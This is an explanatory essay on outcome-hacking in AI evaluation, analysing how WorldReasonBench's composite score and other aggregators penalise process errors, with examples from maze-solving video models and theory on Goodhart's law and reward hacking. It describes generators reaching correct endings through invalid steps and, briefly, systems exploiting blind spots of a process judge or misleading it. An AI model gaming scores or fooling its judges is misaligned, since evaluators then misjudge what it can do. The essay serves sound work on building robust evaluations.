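# Outcome-hacking and composite evaluation scores: whether a penalty on process errors stops systems from optimising the final result

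## What outcome-hacking is and how composite scores try to catch it

In the evaluation of AI systems, outcome-hacking means reaching a correct final result through a faulty process. For example, a video model turns a starting image and a written instruction into a short clip. Suppose the image shows a maze with a toy car at the entrance, and the instruction is to drive the car to the red square. In the clip, the car rolls down a corridor, passes through a wall and stops on the red square. Someone who looks only at the last frame would think the maze was solved, but the full clip shows that the car never found a route through it.

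The system that made the clip is the generator. A generator can also be a language model writing out the solution to a maths problem, or an agent doing a task on a computer. The outcome is the final result, here the car on the red square, and the process is everything that happens on the way. Outcome-hacking means that the outcome counts as correct even though the process contains an error. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) brought the term into video evaluation. It describes only the clip and doesn't imply that the video model intends to cheat.

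Wan2.2, an open-source video model, produces such clips on long mazes, according to *Video Models Reason Early* (2026). When the correct path takes longer to travel than the clip lasts, the model often breaks through the maze to reach the goal instead of producing a valid path that stops partway. *MMGR* (2025) reports related failures in image models. GPT-4o-image altered the maze in 60% to 95% of cases and reached the target in 72.5% to 90%, but its overall scores were near zero. The Nano-banana image models mostly left the maze alone, but their paths crossed walls in 12.5% to 47.5% of cases.

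Any such count depends on what qualifies as an error, and evaluators define errors differently. *VGI-Bench* (2026) counts a wall-crossing only if the car visibly passes through to the other side; grazing a wall or briefly overlapping its outline is allowed. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes a frame-by-frame check of Google's Veo that treats jumping over walls, clipping through boundaries and any change in the goal's position as invalid moves. A car that clips the corner of a wall might therefore pass under the VGI-Bench rule but fail under the Veo one.

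### Mismeasurement and optimisation

The word "hacking" can refer to two different problems. The first is measurement error, in which a score misjudges outputs that nobody optimised for it. If an evaluator checks only the last frame of a maze clip in which the path crosses a wall, it credits the generator with a skill it doesn't have, even if nobody trained the generator on maze scores. The remedy is to measure better. The second problem arises when developers optimise a generator for the score until its outputs exploit whatever the score leaves out. A flaw that used to affect a few clips can then affect most of them, because clips with that flaw score well.

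Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. A measure becomes a target for a generator only when somebody applies optimisation pressure, which means training, selecting or tuning the generator to raise the measure.

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, a score (the reward) rates them, and training adjusts the generator to make highly rated outputs more likely. Over many rounds, this shifts the generator towards whatever earns reward, including wall-crossings if the reward does not account for them.

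Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n candidates for the same task, and a selector keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n increases the optimisation pressure because the selected candidate has to outscore more alternatives.

Selection alone can raise a measured success rate much more than the true one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a generator solves a maze validly in 5% of its clips, reaches the goal through a wall in another 25%, and never arrives in the remaining 70%. Judged by last frames, its success rate is 30%, but its true rate is 5%. If it makes 16 independent clips per maze and randomly keeps one that ends at the goal, the measured rate rises to 99.7%. The true rate rises only to about 17%, because five out of six goal-reaching clips went through a wall. The overstatement therefore grows from 25 percentage points to 83.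 A selector that could also detect every wall-crossing would find a valid solution for 56% of mazes.

Goodhart's law has a mathematical version. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimisation as keeping only the outputs with M above some threshold, then raising the threshold. On this model, picking the best of many samples counts as optimisation, even without retraining.

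The effect on the goal depends on how common very large discrepancies are. If ξ follows a normal distribution, M and G lose their correlation among the top scores, but extremely slowly. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scores turns negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the regime in which optimising the measure harms the goal. Intuitively, the highest scores go to outputs with enormous errors in their favour. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100, so the power-law result doesn't apply to them literally, but it still makes sense to check the top-scoring outputs, since the average ones may look fine.

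*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets some tall players who aren't very good.
- Causal: the measure tracks a feature that goes along with quality without producing it. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers may be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length gives longer answers and no gain in quality.
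- Adversarial: the generator actively manipulates the measure. The same 2022 paper considered the models in its experiments too weak for this and expected that later ones might manage it.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which measure and goal went together. Under weak optimisation there may be no visible fault at all.

The extremal mechanism matters most for composite scores because evaluators usually validate a score on existing generators, where an extremal failure would stay hidden. A score can therefore rank today's generators very well and still be a poor training target.

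### How WorldReasonBench builds its score

A composite score combines an outcome measure and a process measure into a single number per generator, so that process errors lower it. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this for video generators. Each of its 436 cases gives the generator an image and an instruction, and the generator has to show how the scene develops. Each case also has five to seven questions with known answers. A vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) answers the questions from the clip alone, and a language model then marks each answer right or wrong. The model that decides whether the steps are valid is called the process judge. In this benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, does both the answering and the marking.

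The questions come in four types, and Wu and colleagues map each type to a "phase" of reasoning. The sample questions below are made up, but they build on the paper's example of an apple dropping from a branch.

| Question type | Share of questions | Phase | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 28.4% | State | Is the apple on the ground at the end? |
| Detail | 24.7% | Fidelity | Is it still one whole red apple? |
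| Temporal | 19.7% | Process | Does it leave the branch before it lands? |
| Reasoning | 27.1% | Mechanism | Does it speed up as it falls? |

The score for each phase is the fraction of its questions that come out right. From the four phase scores Wu and colleagues compute an outcome score, a process score and the difference between them, which they call the reasoning gap:

s_out = (s_state + s_fidelity) / 2

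s_dyn = (s_process + s_mechanism) / 2

reasoning gap = s_out − s_dyn

Wan2.2-14B, a version of the model that had trouble with mazes, scores 30.9% on state, 26.1% on fidelity, 9.3% on process and 18.5% on mechanism. The first two scores give an s_out of 28.5% and the last two give an s_dyn of 13.9%, so the gap is 14.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues interpret a large positive gap as a sign of outcome-hacking, where clips look right in still frames but fail in motion.

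Factual questions can concern the initial state as well as the final one, so s_out scores static content in general, not only the ending. The reasoning gap is also a difference between averages, so it describes a generator's overall profile rather than individual clips of the kind in the maze example. It will be positive if temporal questions are simply harder than factual ones, and a generator could show a positive gap even if none of its clips combined a fully correct ending with a wrong process.

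The headline score is

Score_PR = Acc_QA^0.8 × s_dyn^0.2

where Acc_QA is accuracy over all the questions, static and dynamic together. This is a weighted geometric mean. The exponents add up to 1, so a generator whose s_dyn equals its Acc_QA gets that same number back, and a generator with a lower s_dyn gets less. For Wan2.2-14B, an Acc_QA of about 22.1% and an s_dyn of 13.9% give a Score_PR of about 20.1%. The weak process score costs it two points.

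Wu and colleagues call the s_dyn term a "second-order penalty on outcome-hacking", meaning a secondary one, because process and mechanism questions already count within Acc_QA and s_dyn counts them again with a small weight. They wanted question accuracy to stay dominant so that readers could still interpret the score. With an exponent of 1 on Acc_QA, the score would be plain accuracy, and with an exponent of 0 it would be s_dyn alone.

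The paper defines Acc_QA in two slightly inconsistent ways. The main text counts every question equally, while the appendix that justifies the weights takes an equal mean of the four phase scores, so that process and mechanism contribute exactly a quarter each. The two definitions agree only if each phase has the same number of questions, but temporal questions make up a fifth of the total and static questions about 53%. For Wan2.2-14B, weighting the phases by their share of questions gives the 22.1% above, and the equal mean gives 21.2%. The difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but counting by question slightly favours generators that are strong on static content.

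Wu and colleagues use Score_PR to rank eleven existing generators. They say they have not validated it as a reward for fine-tuning a generator, so their results don't show whether optimising for the score would make it a worse measure, which is Goodhart's problem.

### Other ways to join the scores

The rule that joins the measures is the aggregator, and a weighted geometric mean is only one option. Take a generator with an outcome score of 0.9 and a process score of 0.1:

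- The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two, which gives 0.5.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, which gives 0.3.
- The minimum keeps the lower score, which gives 0.1.
- A gate gives credit for the outcome only if the process also passes, which gives 0 here under any pass mark above 0.1; the VIPER metric is a gate on individual clips.

Wu and colleagues also define a harsher composite, the bottleneck score. It multiplies all four phase scores, with exponents of 0.2 for state and fidelity and 0.3 for process and mechanism, so it drops sharply when any one phase score nears zero. They find it useful for spotting severe failures but think it can be too conservative for a headline ranking.

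## What the second-order penalty does to a generator's score

Developers can raise a generator's Score_PR by improving its outcomes, its process or both, and the formula determines how much each kind of improvement raises the score. Wu and colleagues don't calculate these effects, so the algebra below is an independent derivation from their formula. The generators H and B in the examples are fictional.

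Let o stand for the outcome score s_out, d for the process score s_dyn and A for question accuracy. Taking accuracy as the equal mean of the four phase scores gives A = (o + d)/2. The headline score then has two equivalent forms:

Score_PR = A^0.8 × d^0.2 = A × (d/A)^0.2

The second form shows the penalty as a separate factor, which is 1 when the outcome score o equals the process score d. If o is twice d, the factor is 0.92, so the generator's score is 8% below its accuracy. The score is 13% below accuracy if o is three times d, and 28% below if o is nine times d. If d is higher than o, the factor exceeds 1 and the score is slightly above accuracy.

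The penalty lowers real generators' scores only slightly. Among the eleven that Wu and colleagues rank, the deduction ranges from 0.7 points for Google's Veo 3.1-Fast (36.0% accuracy, 35.3% Score_PR) to 2.3 points for three others. Wan2.6, one of those three, is ahead of Kling on accuracy (34.7% to 34.0%) but behind it on Score_PR (32.4% to 32.7%). Neither ranking of the two is reliable, because the comparison uses only 80 cases per generator and the 95% confidence intervals extend about six points either way.

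### The exchange rate between process and outcome

For a small reasoning gap, the penalty has a simple form. Since d lies half a gap below A, the ratio d/A equals 1 − (o − d)/(2A). Raising a number just below 1 to the power 0.2 leaves about a fifth of its distance from 1, so the penalty factor is roughly 1 − 0.1(o − d)/A. Multiplying by A gives

Score_PR ≈ A − 0.1 × (o − d) = 0.4o + 0.6d

Near o = d, the penalty is therefore small and linear in the gap, so a ten-point gap lowers the score by one point. For Wan2.2-14B, which has a gap of 14.6 points, the approximation gives a score of 19.7% and the exact formula gives 19.5%. At wider gaps, the approximation somewhat overestimates the score.

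The exact formula also shows what happens when only one side improves. One extra point of outcome raises the score by 0.4 × (d/A)^0.2 points. That number is positive for any d above zero, so the score always rises with o, however wide the gap already is. An extra point of process raises A by the same amount and makes the penalty smaller as well. Dividing the second gain by the first gives the exchange rate:

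value of a process point / value of an outcome point = 1.25 + 0.25 × (o/d)

For gaps of ordinary size, the penalty's only effect on incentives is to make a process point worth 1.5 to 2 outcome points, whereas under plain question accuracy it is always worth one. A process point is worth 1.5 outcome points at o = d and 2 at o = 3d. For the eleven real generators, it is worth between about 1.6 and 1.8, based on their phase scores.

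The same rate applies when one side improves at the other's expense. Suppose further training makes a balanced generator better at endings but worse at the steps leading to them. Its score still rises if it loses less than about two-thirds of a process point for each outcome point it gains. Under plain accuracy the limit would be a full point. Starting from 0.5 on both sides, a gain of ten outcome points and a loss of six process points raises the score slightly, to 0.503, while a loss of seven would lower it to 0.497. At o = 3d the limit tightens to half a process point per outcome point, so the penalty gets stricter as the imbalance grows, but slowly.

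These rates depend on the equal-mean definition of accuracy. If every question counts equally instead, a process point is worth about 0.88 outcome points under plain accuracy, and the penalty raises this to about 1.35 at o = d. The penalty still favours process under this definition, but part of its effect offsets the larger number of static questions.

Comparing exponents alone can be misleading. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent systems that produce long videos, multiplies a quality score to the power 3/4 by a process score to the power 1/4. Its process exponent is higher than the 0.2 in Score_PR, but the exchange rate is much lower, with a process point worth only a third of a quality point when the two scores are equal. This is because process questions already make up half of A in WorldReasonBench, and two-thirds of the weight on d near balance comes through A. VAHBench's quality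 term excludes process, so process affects the score only through the 1/4 exponent.

### Ranking two generators

Consider generator H, which usually gets the ending right (o = 0.9) but usually by a faulty process (d = 0.3), and generator B, which is mediocre at both (o = d = 0.5). The table applies several aggregators to them, including the bottleneck score from Wu and colleagues' appendix. If a generator's two outcome phases are equal and its two process phases are equal, the bottleneck score simplifies to o^0.4 × d^0.6.

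| Rule | H | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy A alone | 0.600 | 0.500 | H |
| Score_PR | 0.522 | 0.500 | H |
| Geometric mean of o and d | 0.520 | 0.500 | H |
| Bottleneck score | 0.466 | 0.500 | B |
| Arithmetic mean of A and d | 0.450 | 0.500 | B |
| Geometric mean of A and d | 0.424 | 0.500 | B |
| Minimum of A and d | 0.300 | 0.500 | B |

The penalty cuts H's ten-point lead by nearly eight points, but H still wins. B would come first if the exponent on d rose from the published 0.2 to just above about 0.26, with the exponent on A falling to 0.74. A modest change in a somewhat arbitrary weight would therefore change which generator wins.

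The inputs matter as much as the aggregator. A geometric mean of o and d keeps H ahead of B, while an arithmetic mean of A and d puts B ahead, although people usually consider the geometric mean stricter. The arithmetic mean is stricter here because A already contains d, so averaging the two gives process three-quarters of the weight.

A penalty may also have little effect on a ranking because the ranked systems rarely trigger it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, takes the harmonic mean of four competencies and multiplies it by a misuse penalty and an integrity gate. The gate drops to zero if the agent uses data that the task withholds. When the benchmark's developers recomputed the ranking with other versions of the misuse term, including doubled and quadrupled ones, the term had a limited effect. It was above zero in only 19% of trials and averaged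 0.023. This is some evidence about current agents, but much weaker evidence about what agents would do if developers trained them on the same score without the term.

### Choosing what to improve

Ranking compares finished generators, but when a development team uses the same formula to decide what to work on next, the difficulty of each improvement also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator starts at 0.3 on both outcome and process, and that a process point takes three times as much effort as an outcome point. With the same total effort, the team can gain thirty outcome points, ten process points, or seven and a half of each.

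| Rule | 30 outcome points (o = 0.6, d = 0.3) | 10 process points (o = 0.3, d = 0.4) | 7.5 of each (o = d = 0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy A alone | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| Score_PR | 0.415 | 0.359 | 0.375 |
| Bottleneck score | 0.396 | 0.357 | 0.375 |
| Geometric mean of A and d | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.375 |
| Minimum of A and d | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.375 |

Under Score_PR, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on outcomes, as it would be without the penalty. Under the minimum, the other pure strategy beats that plan, 0.350 to 0.300, because outcome work can't raise the minimum while d is the lower number. The balanced plan scores higher than either.

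The penalty changes a team's decision only when a process point takes more effort to gain than an outcome point, but by a factor smaller than the exchange rate. For a balanced generator, that factor is between 1 and 1.5. Below this range, process work is already the better choice under plain accuracy, and above it, outcome work remains the better choice even with the penalty. A higher exponent on d widens the range. If a process point takes p times as much effort as an outcome point, the exponent must exceed (p − 1)/(p + 1) for process work to be the better choice for a balanced generator. This threshold is one-third when p is 2 and one-half when p is 3.

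Near o = d, a process point is worth about 1.5 outcome points under both the bottleneck score and Score_PR. The two rates diverge as the gap between o and d widens, because the bottleneck rate is 1.5 × (o/d). At o = 3d, a process point is worth 4.5 outcome points under the bottleneck score and 2 under Score_PR.

This affects when a team would switch to process work. At a cost of three, the bottleneck score makes process work the better use of the budget once o exceeds 2d, the point the generator in the example reaches after its thirty outcome points. A team with a larger budget would start splitting it between outcome and process from there. Under Score_PR, the switch comes only at o = 7d. With d at 0.3, o would have to reach 2.1, but its maximum is 1, so the formula would favour outcome work until every ending was perfect.

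### What averaging hides

All of these calculations use averages over many clips, so they don't show which clips had the right outcome and which had the right process. Suppose each clip's outcome is either right or wrong, and so is its process. One generator gets both right in half its clips and both wrong in the other half. A second generator reaches the correct ending by a faulty process in half its clips. In the other half, its steps are valid but the ending is wrong, for instance because the car stays inside the corridors but the clip ends before it arrives.

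Both generators have o = 0.5 and d = 0.5. Their reasoning gap is zero, so the penalty has no effect and Score_PR is 0.5 for each. A gate on individual clips, like the one in VIPER, gives the first generator 0.5 and the second 0. Every correct ending from the second generator is a case of outcome-hacking, but neither Score_PR nor the reasoning gap shows this.

This happens because Wu and colleagues average accuracy and process over the cases before combining them. If they computed Score_PR for each clip and then averaged, the first generator would still get 0.5 but the second would get 0.29. Averaging first has a practical advantage, though. Only two or three of the questions on each case are dynamic, so a single clip's process score is very coarse and would often be zero.

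The same problem makes the comparison of H and B less clear. If clips are all-or-nothing in this way, H must get both the ending and the process right in between 20% and 30% of its clips, because its correct endings and correct processes have to overlap. B's share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. An evaluator who wants clips that are right from start to finish therefore can't choose between H and B using any aggregator that takes only the averages o and d as inputs.

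### Does a good ending deserve credit?

One could object that a useful score should rise with o, because a generator that identifies the red square and delivers an intact car to it has done something that a generator producing noise has not. Penalising the gap too heavily is also dangerous. If a score had the form A − λ(o − d) with λ above 0.5, it would fall whenever endings improved, and developers could raise it by spoiling correct endings. Score_PR never creates that incentive, and near balance it behaves like this form with λ = 0.1.

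This seems right, though incomplete. Giving credit for endings is harmless unless better endings can make up for a worse process. H scores higher than B because it gains more from its endings than it loses for its faulty steps.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that every weighted arithmetic mean allows this kind of substitution. If a critical dimension has a weight of 0.2, a system that scores zero on it and full marks on everything else gets 0.8 overall, and ranks above a system that scores 0.7 on every dimension. The paper recommends checking the critical requirement separately and using the composite score to rank only the systems that meet it.

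The proof doesn't apply directly to Score_PR, because Score_PR is a geometric mean and a generator with d = 0 gets zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a composite indicator of how efficiently organisations use AI models, explains that an arithmetic mean lets a strong metric fully offset a weak one, while in a geometric mean a metric close to zero pulls the whole product down. But with an exponent of 0.2, the metric has to be extremely close to zero to have this effect. A generator with o = 0.9 and d = 0.01 would have a bottleneck score of 0.06 but a Score_PR of 0.21, higher than that of any open-source generator in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

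With a gate, a good final result can't make up for a process error. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a machining task in which the agent writes the movements of a cutting tool. If the toolpath fails an initial check for collisions and gouges, the score is zero, no matter how closely the simulated part matches the reference. This is very similar to the maze problem, since the final shape may be fine even though the toolpath is physically impossible.

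Gates can also be gradual. VAHBench multiplies its combined quality and process score by a completeness score, so the total can't exceed the completeness score, apart from a tiny floor. If completeness is 0.25 and everything else is perfect, the total is 25 out of 100, whereas an arithmetic mean of the two numbers would give 62.5 and a geometric mean 50. A process gate like this would give credit for a good final result, but only up to the process score.

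Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, keep process checks secondary, as Score_PR does, but with very different consequences. Their benchmark tests AI agents on particle-physics analyses. An agent builds an analysis pipeline on one public dataset. The evaluators then freeze the pipeline and run it on simulated datasets whose true values the agent has never seen. The main penalty measures how far the reported values and uncertainties are from the truth, relative to an expert's analysis of the same data. Further penalties cover the method, for example whether the agent's statistical model fits the data and whether its report agrees with that model. The score is

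S = e^(−2Δ), where Δ = measurement penalty + sum of (weight × check penalty)

The checks have weights from 0.10 to 0.50. Novák and colleagues keep each weight below one so that no single check outweighs the measurement. This holds for equal penalties, since one unit of measurement penalty multiplies the score by 0.14, while one unit on the goodness-of-fit check, which has a weight of 0.30, multiplies it by 0.55. But a check can fail by several units. The goodness-of-fit penalty can reach 4.3, which removes 92% of the score. To offset this loss through better measurement, an agent would need uncertainties 3.6 times smaller and still accurate, which is equivalent to having 13 times as much data. The formula allows this substitution, but it is very difficult in practice. A check with a secondary weight can therefore still have a severe effect, depending on how large its penalty can grow and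 how the formula turns that penalty into a score.

Novák and colleagues also submitted deliberately flawed analyses to test how they would be scored. On a task to measure the mass and signal strength of the Higgs boson, an analysis that skipped the calibration of the detected particles got 4% of the expert's score, and one that understated its uncertainties got 34%. Other serious faults reduced the score relatively little. An analysis that ignored part of the data still got 76%, and on a separate calibration task, a submission with fabricated test particles kept 69%.

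Much of the protection comes from the outcome test. An agent that simply reports the published Higgs mass of 125 GeV is wrong on a dataset where the true mass is 115 GeV, and such submissions got less than 1% of the expert's score. In a simplified simulation of the scoring, a memorised answer beat the expert analysis on a single dataset with the standard mass. Over ten datasets, each of the seven types of flawed analysis in the simulation scored below the expert at least 96% of the time. When the same pipeline has to find many different hidden answers, a faulty process seldom produces correct outcomes, which leaves fewer flawed analyses for the process checks to catch. WorldReasonBench, by contrast, scores a single clip per case under each type of instruction, so a clip that reaches the right ending through a faulty process keeps its full outcome credit and loses points only on the process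 questions.

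## When a penalty of limited size can deter at all

A penalty deters outcome-hacking when it takes more from a generator's score than the hacking adds. Let h be the extent of the hacking, for example the share of a generator's clips that reach the goal by passing through a wall, and suppose each unit of h adds b to the score. Whether a penalty of weight λ removes the hacking depends on how the penalty grows with h and on how many of the errors the process judge catches.

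### Linear and quadratic penalties

With a linear penalty λh, the net gain from h units of hacking is (b − λ)h, where b is the gain per unit before the penalty. If λ is greater than b, every unit of hacking lowers the score, so the best h is zero. If λ is less than b, every unit still raises the score, so the generator does best by hacking as much as it can. Setting λ just below b therefore reduces the gain from hacking without changing which behaviour scores highest.

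A quadratic penalty λh²/2 is very mild when h is small. The net gain, bh − λh²/2, is highest at h = b/λ, which is above zero for any finite λ. With b = 1 and λ = 5, a linear penalty eliminates the hacking, but a quadratic one leaves h at 0.2, so a fifth of the clips still go through walls.

*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's optimisation textbook, gives general versions of both results. It replaces constraints with penalties for violating them. A penalty is "exact" if some finite weight recovers the solution of the original problem. A linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the objective gains per unit of violation and so corresponds to b. A quadratic penalty generally isn't exact at any weight, and leaves a violation of roughly the multiplier divided by the weight.

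The guarantee for linear penalties is only local, so a large violation may still bring a net gain when a small one doesn't. In one of the chapter's examples, the gain grows with the square of the violation, and a quadratic penalty with a weight below 10 does not limit the violation at all.

The "second-order" penalty in Score_PR is close to linear, at about 0.1 per unit of reasoning gap. An extra unit of outcome adds 0.5 through question accuracy, so the penalty is far too small to cancel the gain from improving only the outcome.

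How well a quadratic penalty deters hacking also depends on what the evaluator squares. A single clip either crosses a wall or doesn't, so its h is 0 or 1. At λ = 5, the quadratic penalty on a crossing is 2.5, which is more than the crossing adds to the score. Some hacking remains worthwhile only if the evaluator squares an average over many clips, or if errors vary in size, as when a car cuts a corner by a few pixels.

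### Imperfect detection

If the process judge catches only a share p of the errors, the expected weight of the penalty falls from λ to pλ. In the example, catching half the errors reduces the weight from 5 to 2.5. The linear penalty still removes all the hacking, but the quadratic penalty leaves h at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The linear penalty works only if λ exceeds b/p, so with λ = 5 it fails once the judge catches fewer than a fifth of the errors.

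This calculation assumes that the judge misses errors at random, which is optimistic. Suppose it always misses crossings that last only two frames. Then p is zero for those crossings, and training will shift the generator towards them because they are never penalised. A detection rate measured before training will therefore overstate how much the penalty deters errors.

Under best-of-n selection, a heavier penalty may not help. In the earlier maze example with 16 clips, the selector kept a valid solution for about 17% of mazes if it checked only the endings and 56% if it detected every crossing. If the judge catches a random half of the crossings and the selector discards those clips, it keeps a valid solution for about 27%. Raising λ can't improve on this, because the selector already discards every clip in which the judge catches a crossing, so any improvement has to come from better detection.

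### Paying less for outcomes

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills better than curiosity or creative thinking, so strong rewards for scores may lead the teacher to spend less time on what the tests miss.

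In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the measurement is free of noise and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate is 0.5. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, the best rate is zero.

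Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that, in an extreme case, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. In this case, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort into finishing on time, so the fixed wage is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

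An evaluator can therefore encourage a valid process either by rewarding it or by rewarding outcomes less. In the linear example, hacking stops when pλ exceeds b, so halving b has the same effect as doubling the detection rate. With a noisy process judge, a smaller outcome reward can be better than a heavier penalty because it doesn't add to the penalty on valid clips that the judge wrongly flags. However, it also gives the system less incentive to reach correct endings.

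The analogy with AI training is imperfect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, bonuses based on a noisy measure are expensive because workers dislike uncertain pay, and a generator has no such aversion. But they point out that the same pay rates can result if workers waste effort on manipulating the measure, which is closer to outcome-hacking. A generator also has no willingness to do good work for a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent is probably what it learned before it was trained on the score. A video model that has learned from real footage may already keep objects solid much of the time, and weak optimisation is less likely than strong optimisation to undo this.

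### Scores that can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. A proxy is hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, gets more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true value. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms.

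Unhackable proxies are almost impossible for realistic sets of policies. If a system can vary its behaviour continuously and choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions never order any two points in a region with volume in opposite ways, they must rank all the points identically, unless one function is constant. The result still holds when the policies are restricted to those that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

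Adding a process term to a score doesn't prevent outcome-hacking unless the new score ranks every possible policy correctly. Suppose the true goal is 0.2o + 0.8d, where o is the outcome score and d the process score, but the composite is 0.4o + 0.6d. A change that adds ten outcome points and removes four process points raises the composite by 1.6 points but lowers the true goal by 1.2.

Score_PR falls outside the theorem's assumptions because it is a geometric mean of averages over many clips, while Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. This difference is unlikely to do much to prevent outcome-hacking in practice, because any smooth score is almost linear over small changes. If the score weighs outcome and process differently from the true goal, and training can change the two independently,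 some small change will raise the score and lower the true goal.

The result is different for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, including one that doesn't reproduce the full true ranking. Wu and colleagues compare a finite set of eleven generators, so a composite could rank all eleven without a reversal and still be hackable once training produces a twelfth.

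Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it covers policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five.

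Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. If the reference is the generator before training, a score that encourages some wall-crossings would not count as hackable as long as the trained generator does better overall.

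### Attributes the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value every attribute, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

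Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's total utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough. They illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the proxy contains only ad revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens with every other pair.

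A composite score with a process term avoids this problem for process itself, and even a modest weight on that term can make a large difference. Suppose outcome (o) and process (d) compete so that o² + d² can't exceed 1, and the true goal is again 0.2o + 0.8d. The table shows where fully optimising each score would lead.

| Score being optimised | o | d | True value, as a share of the best possible |
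|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 24% |
| Accuracy, (o + d)/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 86% |
| Score_PR | 0.57 | 0.82 | 93% |
| True goal | 0.24 | 0.97 | 100% |

In this example, including process in the score at all matters much more than giving it the right weight. The example favours composites, however, because each further outcome point requires giving up more on process than the one before. If that trade-off were constant, a small change in the weights could shift the best plan from one extreme to the other.

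The composite still has this problem with anything its process questions leave out. The few dynamic questions on a WorldReasonBench case might check that a car stays in the corridor but not that the maze keeps its shape behind the car. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the proxy measures its attributes perfectly. If the judge can be fooled, it measures apparent validity, and actual validity becomes one of the omitted attributes.

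According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove a related result, that an agent optimising an evaluation signal with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the qualities the signal omits. The prospect of unlimited losses doesn't carry over to benchmark scores, though, because they have a maximum. Once a system passes every question, it gains nothing more by sacrificing other qualities.

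### Which failures a process term can fix

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A process term helps with some more than others.

| Mechanism | Example | Effect of adding a process term |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The selector keeps a clip because the evaluator overrated its ending | Reduces the noise if its own errors are independent |
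| Causal | The car gets to the red square without finding a route | Reduces or removes the credit |
| Extremal | Heavy training produces clips unlike any that evaluators checked | Helps only if the judge still works on such clips |
| Adversarial | The generator produces steps that mislead the judge | Gives the generator another measure to manipulate |

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that regressional failure is unavoidable, since selecting for any inexact measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both can be right, because evaluators can discount top scores for expected inflation even if they can't remove the errors. Averaging in a second measure reduces the errors themselves. If the two measures have equally large, independent errors, the error variance halves, but if the errors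 have a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only 10%. Some correlation is likely in WorldReasonBench, where the same model answers and marks both the static and the dynamic questions.

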